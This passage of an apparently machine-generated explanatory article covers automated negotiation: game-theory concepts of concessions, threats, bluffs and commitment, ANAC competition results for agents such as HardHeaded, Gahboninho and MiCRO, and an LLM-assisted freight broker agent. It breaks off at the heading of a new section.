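# Threats, bluffs and concessions in automated negotiation

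## Concessions, threats and bluffs: the ideas needed to read the evidence

In automated negotiation, computer programs called negotiation agents make, accept and reject offers on behalf of people or organisations, called their principals. Researchers have run yearly competitions between such agents since 2010, and people now use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to haggle over second-hand goods, contracts and meeting times. An agent may get its principal a better deal by conceding slowly, by misleading the other side or by threatening to harm it. These tactics are easy to confuse in a transcript. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from 1950s game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

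### The sale of a bicycle

Suppose a woman is selling her old bicycle online and a student wants to buy it. Keeping the bicycle is worth $120 to her, and the student would pay at most $220. These figures are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept rather than have no deal. Any price between $120 and $220 leaves both better off than no sale, so they have $100 of gain to divide.

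These numbers don't determine the price. The economist Thomas Schelling made this the starting point of his work on bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that at any price inside the range, at least one party would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and if both parties know the limits of the range, the other party knows this too.

Utility is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome. Here it can be the dollars a party gains compared with no sale, so a price of $200 gives the seller 80 and the student 20. This assumes that utility is linear, meaning that each extra dollar matters as much as the last, which is reasonable for sums this small. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal, here 0 for both, written (0, 0).

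An outside option is the best a party can get elsewhere after walking away. If a neighbour has offered the seller $160, her reservation value rises from $120 to $160 and the disagreement point moves to (40, 0). An offer of $100 from the neighbour would change nothing, because she would rather keep the bicycle.

Refusing an offer also becomes riskier as the deadline approaches. If the listing closes on Saturday at noon, a refusal on Tuesday leaves time for more offers, while a refusal at 11:59 on Saturday means no sale. Bargainers therefore have a reason to hold back their best offers until late, and many negotiation programs compute each offer with a formula based on the time remaining.

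A concession is a new offer that is worth less to the party making it than its previous one. If the seller lowers her price from $210 to $195, she has conceded $15. Only the offer's value to the party making it matters. If she keeps the price at $210 but adds a child seat that she has no use for and that the student values at $25, she has conceded nothing, even though the student is better off. Splitting a fixed amount is called distributive bargaining. Integrative bargaining means finding trades like the child seat, which help one side and take little or nothing from the other. An agent can offer generous integrative trades while stubbornly refusing to move on price.

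### Where a threat begins

Holding out means refusing to improve one's offer. Walking away means ending the talks, which leaves both parties at the disagreement point. The student may be sorry to lose the bicycle, but is no worse off than if the listing had never appeared.

A threat is a conditional announcement that one will harm the other side in a way one would otherwise have no reason to. A warning can sound the same, but it states what one would do anyway if the talks fail. Schelling distinguished the two by the speaker's incentives. Some so-called threats only tell the other side what the speaker will want to do when the time comes, while others concern an act the speaker has no wish to perform either before or after the event. A bluff is a false signal about one's values, options or intentions, sent to get better terms.

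Three versions of the seller test these borders. In each she wants $190.

The first seller really has the neighbour's offer of $160 and says she will sell to the neighbour unless the student pays. This is a warning, however brusque she is, because selling to the neighbour is her best remaining move if the student refuses.

The second seller has no other buyer and invents one, so she is bluffing about her outside option. She is not making a threat, because selling to someone else would leave the student no worse off than if the student had never seen the listing. Her risk is that the student tells her to sell to the neighbour. She would then have to back down or lose a sale she wanted.

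The third seller says she will post a damaging review of the student on the marketplace, where buyers are rated too. This is a threat if she would gain nothing by posting it. If she also doesn't intend to post it, her message is both a threat and a bluff.

If the student had turned up two hours late for the viewing, and this seller always posted bad reviews of people who do that, the same sentence would be a warning, or close to one, because she would have posted the review anyway. If she then offered to withhold it for an extra $15, she would be selling a favour compared with what she would otherwise have done, but extorting money for silence compared with how people think a marketplace user ought to behave. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline, so whether her offer counts as one depends on which baseline is used.

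The definitions above use the first, which is what the party would have done if the announcement could not influence anyone. It does not capture everything objectionable about extortion, but experimenters can sometimes check it with software, whereas they mostly have to guess with a human seller. They run the same agent in a setting where its message never reaches the other side and see whether it still does the harmful thing.

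Bluffs about intentions are harder to identify than bluffs about facts. A seller who mentions an invented neighbour is saying something false at the time, but "This is my final offer" may be neither true nor false until somebody refuses it. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to twenty, and whose seller knows this, but who declares himself firmly resolved not to go above sixteen. If the seller gives in, it is unclear whether the buyer fooled him, because the buyer may have meant it or may not have known what he would do next.

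### What a threat is worth

To put a price on these moves one needs a theory of where bargaining ends up. The usual starting point is the work of the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational bargainers of equal skill should expect from a negotiation, and derived the answer from conditions that any reasonable solution ought to meet. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, count four of them:

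- Changing the units or the zero point of either party's utility scale does not change the deal.
- No other available deal is better for both.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.
- If the two positions are mirror images of each other, the parties gain equally.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

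For the bicycle at price *p*, the product is (*p* − 120) × (220 − *p*). It is largest at *p* = 170, where each party gains 50. With linear utilities and a sum of money to share, the solution always gives both sides the same money gain. In barter, the gains can look unequal. In Nash's example, two boys trade without money, and Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. The two scales have no common unit, so one cannot conclude that Bill did better.

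Nash's 1950 model excludes bluffs because it assumes that each side fully knows the other's preferences. It also excludes threats because it covers only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. In the extended model, the parties first choose what each will do if talks fail. Those choices fix the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains measured from that point.

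In the review example, suppose posting the review would leave the seller 10 worse off, through effort and the risk that the marketplace suspends her account, and the student 40 worse off, through lost future dealings. If the student fully believes the threat, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −40). The parties still have 100 to share if they agree. Measured from the new disagreement point, agreement is worth 100 + 50 = 150 to them jointly, so each gains 75. The seller ends with −10 + 75 = 65 and the student with −40 + 75 = 35. They agree on a price of $185 instead of $170, and the seller does not post the review.

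| What the student believes will follow if talks fail | Disagreement point (seller, student) | Price | Seller's gain | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller keeps the bicycle | (0, 0) | $170 | 50 | 50 |
| The seller sells to a neighbour for $160 | (40, 0) | $190 | 70 | 30 |
| The seller posts the review | (−10, −40) | $185 | 65 | 35 |

With these figures, a real rival offer is worth more to the seller than the review. An invented rival offer raises the price by the same $20 if the student believes it, although the seller's true disagreement point is still 0.

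In general, with 100 to share and disagreement utilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first party gets (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2, so only the difference between the disagreement utilities matters. A threat that would reduce the seller's utility by 40 and the student's by 10 would therefore backfire, cutting her share to 35. The student can also make threats. If he can answer her review with one of his own that reduces his utility by 5 and hers by 35, failed talks now lead to (−45, −45). The split returns to 50 each and the price to $170, the same as without threats. But if the talks collapse for some other reason and both carry out their threats, they lose 90 between them instead of nothing.

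The rule about differences does not apply to the kind of threat Schelling had in mind, in which the threatener demands one particular outcome and the other side can only accept or refuse. Suppose the seller could bind herself to post the review unless the student pays exactly $250. Paying leaves the student at −30 and refusing leaves him at −40, so he pays more for the bicycle than it is worth to him. The threat works if he believes her and refusing is worse for him than paying, whether or not the review would hurt her more than him.

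### Why the other side should believe it

Suppose the student refuses to pay $185. Posting the review can no longer get the seller the higher price, and it would leave her with −10. If she doesn't post it, she can get 50 if the ordinary deal at $170 is still open, or 0 if he has left for good. A student who works this out in advance has no reason to pay the extra $15. The threat therefore has little credibility, which is the degree to which the other side expects a party to carry out a threat or a promise.

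Nash acknowledged this gap in his 1953 paper, writing that the theory needs "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments" (quoted in Serrano, 2004, *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*). The 65 in the worked example is what a threat is worth when such an umpire exists, and most negotiations don't have one.

Nash's better-known idea, the Nash equilibrium, does not remove the difficulty. A set of plans is a Nash equilibrium if no party can do better by changing its own plan alone. "The student pays $185; the seller will post the review if he refuses" meets that condition. He would fall from 35 to −40 by refusing, and she loses nothing by planning to post as long as he pays. Because he pays, she never has to carry out the threat, even if doing so would be irrational. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, the economist Reinhard Selten saw that equilibria can contain such irrational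 strategies and proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection. It requires each plan to be the best one available from every point in the game onward, including points that the parties never expect to reach. After a refusal, posting is not her best plan, so the threat fails the test and the price goes back to $170.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives Schelling much of the credit for this change in the theory. Selten remarked in 1964 that the cooperative theory of the time assumed people could bind themselves to threats and promises but did not explain how. He took this question from Schelling.

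Repeated dealings can do some of the umpire's job. A woman who sells a hundred bicycles a year may post the review at a loss today because later buyers will read it and pay up. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in an endlessly repeated game with contracts than in Nash's one-off setting. But if later buyers never learn what happened, the seller loses 10 without building a reputation.

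### Commitment, and bargaining through a delegate

Without an umpire or a reputation, a threatener can try to change her own incentives beforehand by making a commitment, which is an observable step that binds a party in advance to a later action. In an ordinary price negotiation, a party can gain strength by giving up the freedom to concede. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher proves nothing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Going higher is now against his interest, and the seller can only accept the offer or refuse it.

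Schelling listed several weaknesses in this device. The seller can find the third party and pay them a modest sum to cancel the bet. Vague terms weaken a commitment because they make it easier to escape. If a threat fails, both sides would like to undo the commitment behind it, but they may disagree about how, since different ways lead to different deals.

Worst of all, both parties may commit at once. If the bicycle seller has bound herself to take no less than $200 and the student has bound himself to pay no more than $150, they reach an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal, and lose the $100 they could have gained between them by trading. Real commitments are seldom so absolute. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models them as a matter of degree. In the model, a party that backs down from its demand incurs a penalty, and the demands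 that the parties choose determine how firmly they are bound.

Schelling gave two reasons why handing the bargaining to somebody else can be a commitment. A principal can give a delegate instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see this. Or the delegate can have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small accident more believably than the driver it insures, because it will bargain over many more accidents and has to protect its reputation. Incentives can also make a delegate inclined to concede, as when its pay depends on closing a deal and hardly at all on the terms.

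A principal's contract with a delegate must therefore give the delegate proper incentives and give the principal an advantage over the other party. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* studies this problem for a seller who deals with a buyer through an intermediary. A minimum price in the contract can give the seller an advantage, since it raises the point from which the intermediary starts to bargain.

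Delegates can also protect against threats. Schelling observed that an extortionate threat often works only if the threatener can attach it to some legitimate negotiation. Negotiators who are sent to discuss tariffs on cheese and cars, and have no authority to consider anything else, are poor targets for a threat about a third tariff. Similarly, a student's delegate with authority only over the price would be a poor target for a threat about reviews, provided the seller knows this before she commits to the threat. Under a more recent proposal, the delegate can still hear threats but has an extra aim, called a surrogate goal, so that threats target something its principal does not care about.

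The delegates in much of the recent evidence are language-model agents. Such an agent consists of a model that has learned from large amounts of text to write plausible continuations, and software that turns the model's text into actions such as sending or accepting an offer. The agent works from its principal's instructions, usually in plain English, and from the other side's messages.

Whether sending an agent commits the principal depends on Schelling's conditions. In the simplest arrangement, the instructions are private and the principal can rewrite them in seconds. The other side sees only a sentence such as "I am not authorised to go below $200", which the agent can send whether or not it is true. If the principal published the instructions and locked them until Saturday noon, the principal would really be committed to the $200 minimum, and a student whose own agent had a locked limit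 of $150 would not get the bicycle.

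## Concession strategies in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

A program that negotiates on someone's behalf needs a rule for when to concede and by how much. The first computer scientists to write such programs borrowed a rule from the economics of wage disputes. Later designers preferred rules that need less information. Since 2010, researchers have been able to see how those rules perform against each other in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC).

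### Who should concede next

The older rule comes from the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both agents make an offer at the same time. If either agent rates the other's offer at least as highly as its own, they have a deal. If not, each agent can repeat its offer in the next round or make one that is better for the other side. An agent cannot take back a concession, and if both repeat their offers in the same round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

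So somebody has to move. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested in 1930 that it will be the party less willing to risk a breakdown, and he gave a way of measuring this willingness:

risk limit = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / (utility of own offer − utility of no deal)

In the bicycle example, the seller's reservation value is $120 and the student's is $220. She asks $200 and he offers $150, so she would gain $80 from her own offer and $30 from his. If she insists on $200, the talks collapse with probability *q* and he gives in with probability 1 − *q*. Her expected gain is then $80 × (1 − *q*), which is more than the certain $30 from accepting his offer as long as *q* is below 50/80, or 0.625. The student would gain $70 from his own offer and $20 from hers, so his limit is 50/70, or about 0.71. Because he can tolerate the greater risk, she has to concede.

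She needs to concede only until the student's limit is lower than hers. At $190 both limits are 0.571. At $189 hers is 0.565 and his is 0.557, so he concedes next.

Under this rule, the party whose offer has the smaller product of gains always has to concede. Her $200 offer had a product of 80 × 20 = 1,600, and his $150 offer had a product of 30 × 70 = 2,100. Each concession therefore raises the product, and the process ends at or next to the price with the largest product, which is Nash's solution of $170. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this connection in 1956.

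Each agent must know what every offer is worth to the other side, which is a problem when preferences are private. An agent can then work out its own risk limit but can only guess at its opponent's. The student also has an obvious reason to pretend that a high price hurts him more than it does.

### Conceding by the clock, and conceding in kind

In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published a family of strategies that need only a clock. At each moment *t* before a deadline *T*, the agent computes a target utility and makes an offer worth about that much to itself:

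target utility = min + (max − min) × (1 − F(t))

F(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/b)

Here *max* is the utility the agent starts from, and *min* is the lowest it will accept. The constant *k* is the share of that range it concedes in its opening offer, and *b* determines the shape of the curve. With *k* = 0, a minimum of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, an agent with *b* = 0.2 has F = 0.5⁵ = 0.031 at half-time, so it still demands 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.969, or about 0.98. An agent with *b* = 5 has F = 0.5^0.2 = 0.87 and demands about 0.48.

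| Share of time gone | Boulware (*b* = 0.2) | Linear (*b* = 1) | Conceder (*b* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Boulware strategy is named after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive who made unions a single offer and refused to haggle over it. The formula is a little less firm than the name suggests. As the bottom row shows, a Boulware agent eventually concedes as much as a conceder, and an opponent that can wait until the last second will get the full concession.

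A tit-for-tat agent concedes only when its opponent does, and by a similar amount, regardless of how much time is left. Since it cannot see the opponent's utilities, it usually measures a concession by how much the new offer improves its own utility. This can fail when there are several issues, because the opponent may give up something that it values highly but that is worth nothing to the agent, and the agent will not count this as a concession.

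### How the competition works

Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University ran the first ANAC in 2010 with seven teams. In the standard format, two agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can accept the other's latest offer, make a new one, or end the negotiation. Each offer proposes a value for every issue. In one scenario, an electricity company and a large customer negotiate how much the customer will cut its consumption in each of eight time slots. With five possible cuts per slot, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible deals.

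Both agents know the list of possible deals. Each has its own utility function, which the other can't see. It gives every deal a number between 0 and 1 by adding up weighted scores for each issue. In the 2011 competition the agents had three minutes to reach a deal, and both got zero if they ran out of time. Some scenarios also had a discount factor *d*, so that a deal at time *t* (as a fraction of the three minutes) was worth its ordinary utility times *d* to the power *t*.

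An agent's score was its average utility over all its sessions. No agent negotiated against a copy of itself, so being unable to reach a deal with one did not lower an agent's score.

The rules change almost every year. The *ANAC Competition* page in the documentation for NegMAS, the software on which the main league now runs, lists all the changes, including reservation values above zero from 2012, three-way talks from 2015 to 2018, and agents unsure of their own principal's preferences in 2019. In 2024 the organisers let each agent see its opponent's utility function but not the opponent's reservation value, so an agent could work out what any offer was worth to the other side but not when the other side would prefer no deal. Shochan, from the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, won both prizes that year, one for its own gains and one for deals close to the Nash bargaining solution.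 In 2025 the agents had to negotiate several deals instead of one, and entries from Rutgers University and the University of Tehran tied for first place.

### The 2011 competition, measured

The best-documented edition is still an early one, held in 2011. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analyzes its results. Eighteen teams from seven institutions entered, and every pair of agents met in 18 scenarios written by the teams, for a total of 16,524 sessions including repeats. The best eight agents went on to a final with eight scenarios, which the researchers then replayed 30 times to remove the effect of luck.

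HardHeaded, an agent from Delft, won with an average of 0.749. Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan, came second with 0.740 after leading the qualifying round by a wide margin. IAMhaggler2011 came third with 0.686, followed by four agents between 0.678 and 0.681, then ValueModelAgent with 0.617.

To find out whether the winners were simply the stubborn ones, the researchers needed a measure of giving ground. The utility of the final deal won't do, because a session without a deal scores zero however much an agent conceded along the way. They used the concession rate instead, which depends on *m*, the lowest utility the agent ever asked for:

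concession rate = (1 − m) / (1 − utility of the opponent's favourite deal)

The Nice or Die scenario has only three possible deals. Two of them give one side a utility of 1 and the other 0.16, and the third gives each side 0.3. An agent that only proposes its own favourite has a concession rate of 0. If it proposes the even split at least once, its rate is (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.83. If it offers the opponent's favourite, the rate is 1.

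The agents then played two simple opponents. A "hardliner" repeats its favourite deal until time runs out, and a "linear conceder" follows Faratin's formula with *b* = 1. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) had introduced this test in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, where they sorted the 2010 entrants into four types. Competitors concede little to either opponent, conceders concede a lot to both, inverters exploit the linear conceder and yield to the hardliner, and matchers do the opposite. The only matcher in the sample was a plain tit-for-tat agent that the researchers had added themselves, with concession rates of 0.42 against the linear conceder and 0.01 against the hardliner. They attributed the lack of matchers among the real entrants to the fact that tit-for-tat doesn't exploit opponents that concede. The top four agents of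 2010 all exploited the linear conceder, with concession rates of 0.20 or less against it.

For the 2011 finalists the figures look like this:

| Agent | Concession rate against linear conceder | Concession rate against hardliner | Score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.041 | 0.622 | 0.749 |
| Gahboninho | 0.219 | 0.907 | 0.740 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.419 | 0.987 | 0.686 |
| AgentK2 | 0.232 | 0.435 | 0.681 |
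| TheNegotiator | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.141 | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent | 0.169 | 0.876 | 0.678 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.239 | 0.667 | 0.617 |

Agents that conceded less earned more against the linear conceder, and differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in their earnings. Against the hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to earn more, but the relation was weak, accounting for only 20% of the variation. An agent had to concede completely to get anything from the hardliner, and most conceded only partly.

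The 86% figure measures earnings against one artificial opponent, though, and does not show how to win the league. TheNegotiator was nearly as hard on the conceder as HardHeaded was but finished in the middle of the rankings. Gahboninho gave the conceder five times as much as HardHeaded did and almost won.

HardHeaded was also a fairly crude agent. It followed a concession curve its designers had tuned in advance. It used what it learned about the opponent only to choose, from offers equally good for itself, the one the opponent would probably like best. Several rivals used much more sophisticated methods. IAMhaggler2011 forecast the opponent's future offers with a statistical technique called Gaussian process regression and planned its own concessions around the forecast. Baarslag and colleagues concluded that adapting to the opponent made agents robust but did not make them win, because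 a rigid agent does well when the others are flexible enough to concede to its demands.

Gahboninho's designers built it to make adaptive opponents concede. In its first few offers, Gahboninho slowly lowered its demand to a utility of 0.9 and checked whether the opponent seemed to be learning from these moves. It also used the spread of the opponent's offers to estimate how willing the opponent was to concede. If the opponent seemed flexible, Gahboninho then conceded almost nothing, so an opponent trying to adapt could do so only by conceding. If the opponent seemed even less willing to concede than Gahboninho, Gahboninho conceded more, since otherwise both would end with zero. This is why its concession rate against the hardliner was 0.907.

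Cases like this led the organisers, Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues (2015), to remark in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* that being too nice does not benefit an agent, because uncooperative agents will exploit it. They link this to the absence of human emotions, since a program will not reject a deal out of resentment that the other side gets much more. They add that no strategy had performed best in all scenarios.

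### Holding out against conceders, and against its own kind

Whether niceness pays depends on who else is at the table, and the 2011 data allow one to work this out. The researchers ran the sessions that the competition had left out, in which each agent faces a copy of itself. Here is what the top three earned, on average over the eight scenarios:

| Earnings of | against HardHeaded | against Gahboninho | against IAMhaggler2011 |
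|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.913 |
| Gahboninho | 0.574 | 0.713 | 0.912 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.776 |

HardHeaded scored 0.913 against the flexible IAMhaggler2011 but only 0.576 against a copy of itself. IAMhaggler2011 scored 0.611 against HardHeaded, so someone who knew they would face HardHeaded would do better to use IAMhaggler2011 than a copy of HardHeaded, even though IAMhaggler2011 concedes much more.

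If these were the only two agents and a share *x* of opponents were IAMhaggler2011, HardHeaded's expected score would be 0.913*x* + 0.576(1 − *x*) and IAMhaggler2011's would be 0.776*x* + 0.611(1 − *x*). The two scores are equal at *x* = 0.20, so holding out is the better policy when more than about a fifth of opponents are flexible.

Baarslag and colleagues did this more generally, using empirical game theory. They treated the choice of agent as a game and looked for line-ups of eight in which no team could do significantly better by switching to another agent. With only the top three to choose from, they found a stable line-up of six HardHeadeds and two IAMhaggler2011s. The table above shows that neither group would gain by switching to the other's agent, even though HardHeaded scores higher. Each HardHeaded faces five copies of itself and two IAMhaggler2011s and averages 0.672, but would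 get 0.658 if its team switched to IAMhaggler2011. Each IAMhaggler2011 averages 0.635 and would get 0.624 if its team switched to HardHeaded.

A line-up of eight Gahboninhos was also stable, and 92% of possible starting line-ups led to it if teams kept switching to whichever agent did best. This is the main reason the researchers thought Gahboninho more robust than the agent that beat it. With all eight finalists available, a line-up of seven Gahboninhos and one Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent was stable, but most starting line-ups led into an endless cycle of switching, in which HardHeaded always had the top score.

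In the electricity scenario, where interests clashed most, results could be much worse than these averages suggest. Two HardHeaded agents never reached a deal there and scored zero. The only stable line-up in that scenario had seven Gahboninho agents and one HardHeaded, which won. A second team that switched to HardHeaded would have lowered its own score. Game theorists call this pattern Hawk–Dove, in which an aggressive player does well among timid ones but two aggressive players hurt each other.

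Stubbornness was also a disadvantage in a scenario about two housemates choosing groceries. Most of the 1,600 possible deals were poor for both sides, so the agents had to search for the good ones, and agents that barely moved from their favourites seldom found them. A line-up of eight IAMhaggler2011 agents was stable in this scenario.

### MiCRO, which moves only when its opponent does

Much of the research after 2011 went into better opponent models. In 2022, Dave de Jonge published MiCRO, short for "minimal concession in reply to new offers", a strategy that uses no opponent model and did about as well as the best agents of earlier years.

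MiCRO ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself, without needing a utility function. It proposes the best deal first. After that, if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has, MiCRO proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise, it repeats one of its old offers. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for itself as the worst one it is currently prepared to make, and it never goes below its reservation value.

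If both bicycle traders use MiCRO with prices in steps of $5, the seller opens at $220 and the student at $120. She goes to $215, he goes to $125, and so on, until she asks $170. The student was about to offer $170 himself, so he accepts. If he instead repeats $120 until the listing closes, the seller drops once, to $215, in response to his one distinct offer, and then repeats that price. She loses the sale, but he gains nothing by holding out.

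MiCRO counts the opponent's offers but ignores how much utility the opponent gives up in each one. If one side's utility falls steeply from each offer to the next in its ranking and the other's falls gently, both can take the same number of steps but give up very different amounts. De Jonge found that ANAC's older scenarios were mostly balanced in this respect, and suggested that they were too easy to reveal differences between sophisticated and simple agents. He proposed MiCRO as a benchmark for scenarios and other agents, and did not recommend it for practical use.

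With three parties, MiCRO needs a rule for whose offers to count when deciding whether to concede. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) considers counting those of the opponent that has conceded most, the average, or those of the opponent that has conceded least. It adopts the last rule because a hardliner can exploit the other two. If two agents each follow whichever opponent has conceded most, they will keep answering each other's concessions while the third party makes none, and may end up proposing a deal that is very good for the third party and very bad for themselves.

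This meant three such agents could get stuck if one kept accepting an old offer that another kept rejecting, since nobody was making new offers any more. The fix was to count accepting a new deal as a concession too. In tests, the three-party MiCRO beat the ANAC winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018, and negotiations in which every agent used MiCRO were stable in the sense used above.

### Agents that remember

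In most editions, agents carried no information from one session to the next, so they could not acquire a reputation. But in the 2022 league, agents knew their opponent's name, met every opponent 50 times in a row on new, randomly generated scenarios, and could save notes between sessions. In *Learning in automated negotiation*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Renting (2025) reran that league with its 19 agents over 427,500 sessions. Eleven of the agents could learn from earlier encounters.

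The learning agents did better on the whole and took the top four places. When Renting erased their memory after every session, the rankings changed a good deal. DreamTeam109Agent, which came third with its memory, dropped to seventeenth without it. But another learning agent, SmartAgent, did worse with its memory than without.

MiCRO, which has no memory, came tenth in this rerun and ninth in the competition itself, though it came second out of 15 in 2023. Yet when Renting asked which agent to send if everyone else also chooses sensibly, MiCRO was the best answer. Two MiCROs scored 0.820 each, and no other agent scored more than 0.764 against MiCRO. The only other agent that was a best reply to itself was SuperAgent, at 0.767. MiCRO ranked in the middle because it failed to exploit weaker agents or failed to reach deals with them.

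The 2022 league also has a more extreme example of HardHeaded's problem. ProcrastinAgent earned the maximum score of 1.000 against AgentFish, but only 0.377 against a copy of itself and 0.085 against MiCRO, and it finished eleventh. AgentFish reached a deal in 99.7% of its sessions and left its opponents with 0.911 on average, but finished sixteenth.

One entrant, Tjaronchery10Agent, tried to use the 50 meetings to change how its opponents behaved. It refused to concede at all in its first few sessions with each opponent, to force bad deals on them, and relented a little only if three sessions had gone by without result. This is similar to the previous section's example of the woman who sells a hundred bicycles a year, where a loss today can be worthwhile if it changes what later counterparts do.

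Tjaronchery10Agent's strategy worked on some opponents. DreamTeam109Agent became more lenient towards an opponent when past sessions with it had gone badly, and Tjaronchery10Agent scored 0.898 against it, while DreamTeam109Agent scored 0.569. But MiCRO cannot learn from past sessions to yield, and Tjaronchery10Agent scored only 0.261 against it. Tjaronchery10Agent came seventeenth overall. Yielding was also reasonable for DreamTeam109Agent, which scored more by doing so than the 0.383 MiCRO earned by standing firm against Tjaronchery10Agent.

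This stubbornness left 18.4% of sessions without a deal, rising to 32% in the scenarios where the two sides' interests clashed most. Renting notes that these failures benefit nobody, but that agents that risk them still tend to score higher themselves. He also recomputed the ranking for every possible group of two or more of the 19 agents, over half a million in all, and every agent came first in some of them. An agent's rank therefore depends as much on the other agents in the group as on the agent itself, so one should be careful with any claim that ANAC has "shown" tough or soft bargaining to be best.

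### Faratin's curve in a freight office

People who build negotiation agents for business still start from the 1998 formula. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes an agent for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry other firms' goods and want to pay them as little as possible. The broker's offers start low and rise along Faratin's curve. The tests used simulated loads and five kinds of scripted trucking company, with 21,000 negotiations for each strategy.

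A Boulware broker (*b* = 0.6) closed 66.0% of its deals and, in those, kept 72.2% of the range between its highest and lowest acceptable price. A conceder (*b* = 2) closed 72.3% and kept 63.6%. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the Boulware broker kept an average of 0.477 of the range per attempt and the conceder 0.460, a small difference. A broker who loses the customer as well as the load when a negotiation fails might well prefer the conceder. Against the scripted hardliners, the Boulware broker closed no deals and the conceder closed 10.8%.

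No single value of *b* suited every load, so Nguyen and colleagues set *b* based on the price range. Their agent conceded early to secure the truck when the range was narrow and held firm when it was wide.

The broker agent also had to handle an old problem from the monotonic concession protocol. A broker's target price can change in the middle of a conversation, for example when fuel prices jump, and the formula may then produce an offer lower than the last one, which truckers take as bad faith. So the agent finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If it has already passed its new target, it stays at its last offer. A language model bargaining without the formula retracted offers 2.64 times per negotiation. It closed about as many deals as the agent with the formula but saved somewhat less.

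### Pressure without threats

The behaviour of HardHeaded and Tjaronchery10Agent doesn't show how software will behave when it can threaten people, because agents in the main leagues can only propose, accept or leave. If an agent leaves, or time runs out, both sides get amounts that the organisers fixed beforehand, which were zero in 2011 and a reservation value in many later years. An agent can't push its opponent below that point. In the bicycle example, these agents could refuse to sell but couldn't post the review.

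An agent can put pressure on its opponent only by delaying, which also risks impasse. In scenarios with a discount factor, delay reduces the value of a deal. In a 2011 scenario about buying a laptop, the factor was 0.424, so a deal worth 0.80 at the start was worth 0.34 at the deadline. But the value fell by the same proportion for both sides, and an agent that waits usually does so because it expects a better offer, so the delay need not be intended as punishment.

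Agents can still bluff in a limited way with offers alone. Gahboninho acts tough at the start and gives way if the opponent proves tougher. It is hard to say whether this is a false signal about its intentions or just a conditional plan, as it was with Schelling's buyer, who declares that he will not go above sixteen.

The hardliner tests have some bearing on threats because they measure how an agent responds to an opponent that will not move, such as a threatener with a fixed demand. TheNegotiator gave in completely, which was sensible under the rules because any deal was better than zero. The same reasoning is dangerous when the opponent can make the no-deal outcome worse. An agent that accepts anything better than no deal will pay $250 for a bicycle worth $220 to its principal if refusing would bring a damaging enough review. The leagues' results do not show whether designers would have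 kept such an acceptance rule if they had expected opponents who could do this.

The ANAC results also don't show how agents would respond to a verbal threat, because these agents can't use language. In 2015 the organisers listed building agents that can argue for their offers as one of the open challenges. ANAC has since added side leagues in which programs bargain with people or play the war game Diplomacy, and these come closer to testing such responses.

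The freight agent is unusual here because it does converse. A language model can write its messages and read the trucker's, but the formula that sets the price never receives the text. Nguyen and colleagues see practical advantages in this separation. A smaller and cheaper model can handle the wording, the same situation always produces the same price, and the broker can switch models without affecting the bargaining. The separation also protects the price from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in an ordinary message. For the same reason, a trucker could not change the price with a threat or with a truthful warning that another broker has offered more.

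## Explicit threats and anger in earlier software negotiators

Programs could make threats long before the freight agent or ANAC. In the 1980s and 1990s, some computer scientists wanted negotiation software that could argue for its proposals, and they included threats among the arguments. Later researchers had programs bargain with people and express anger at unfavorable offers. The programs in both lines of work predate today's language models and followed hand-written rules or scripts, so one can see exactly why they acted as they did.

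### A mediator's program

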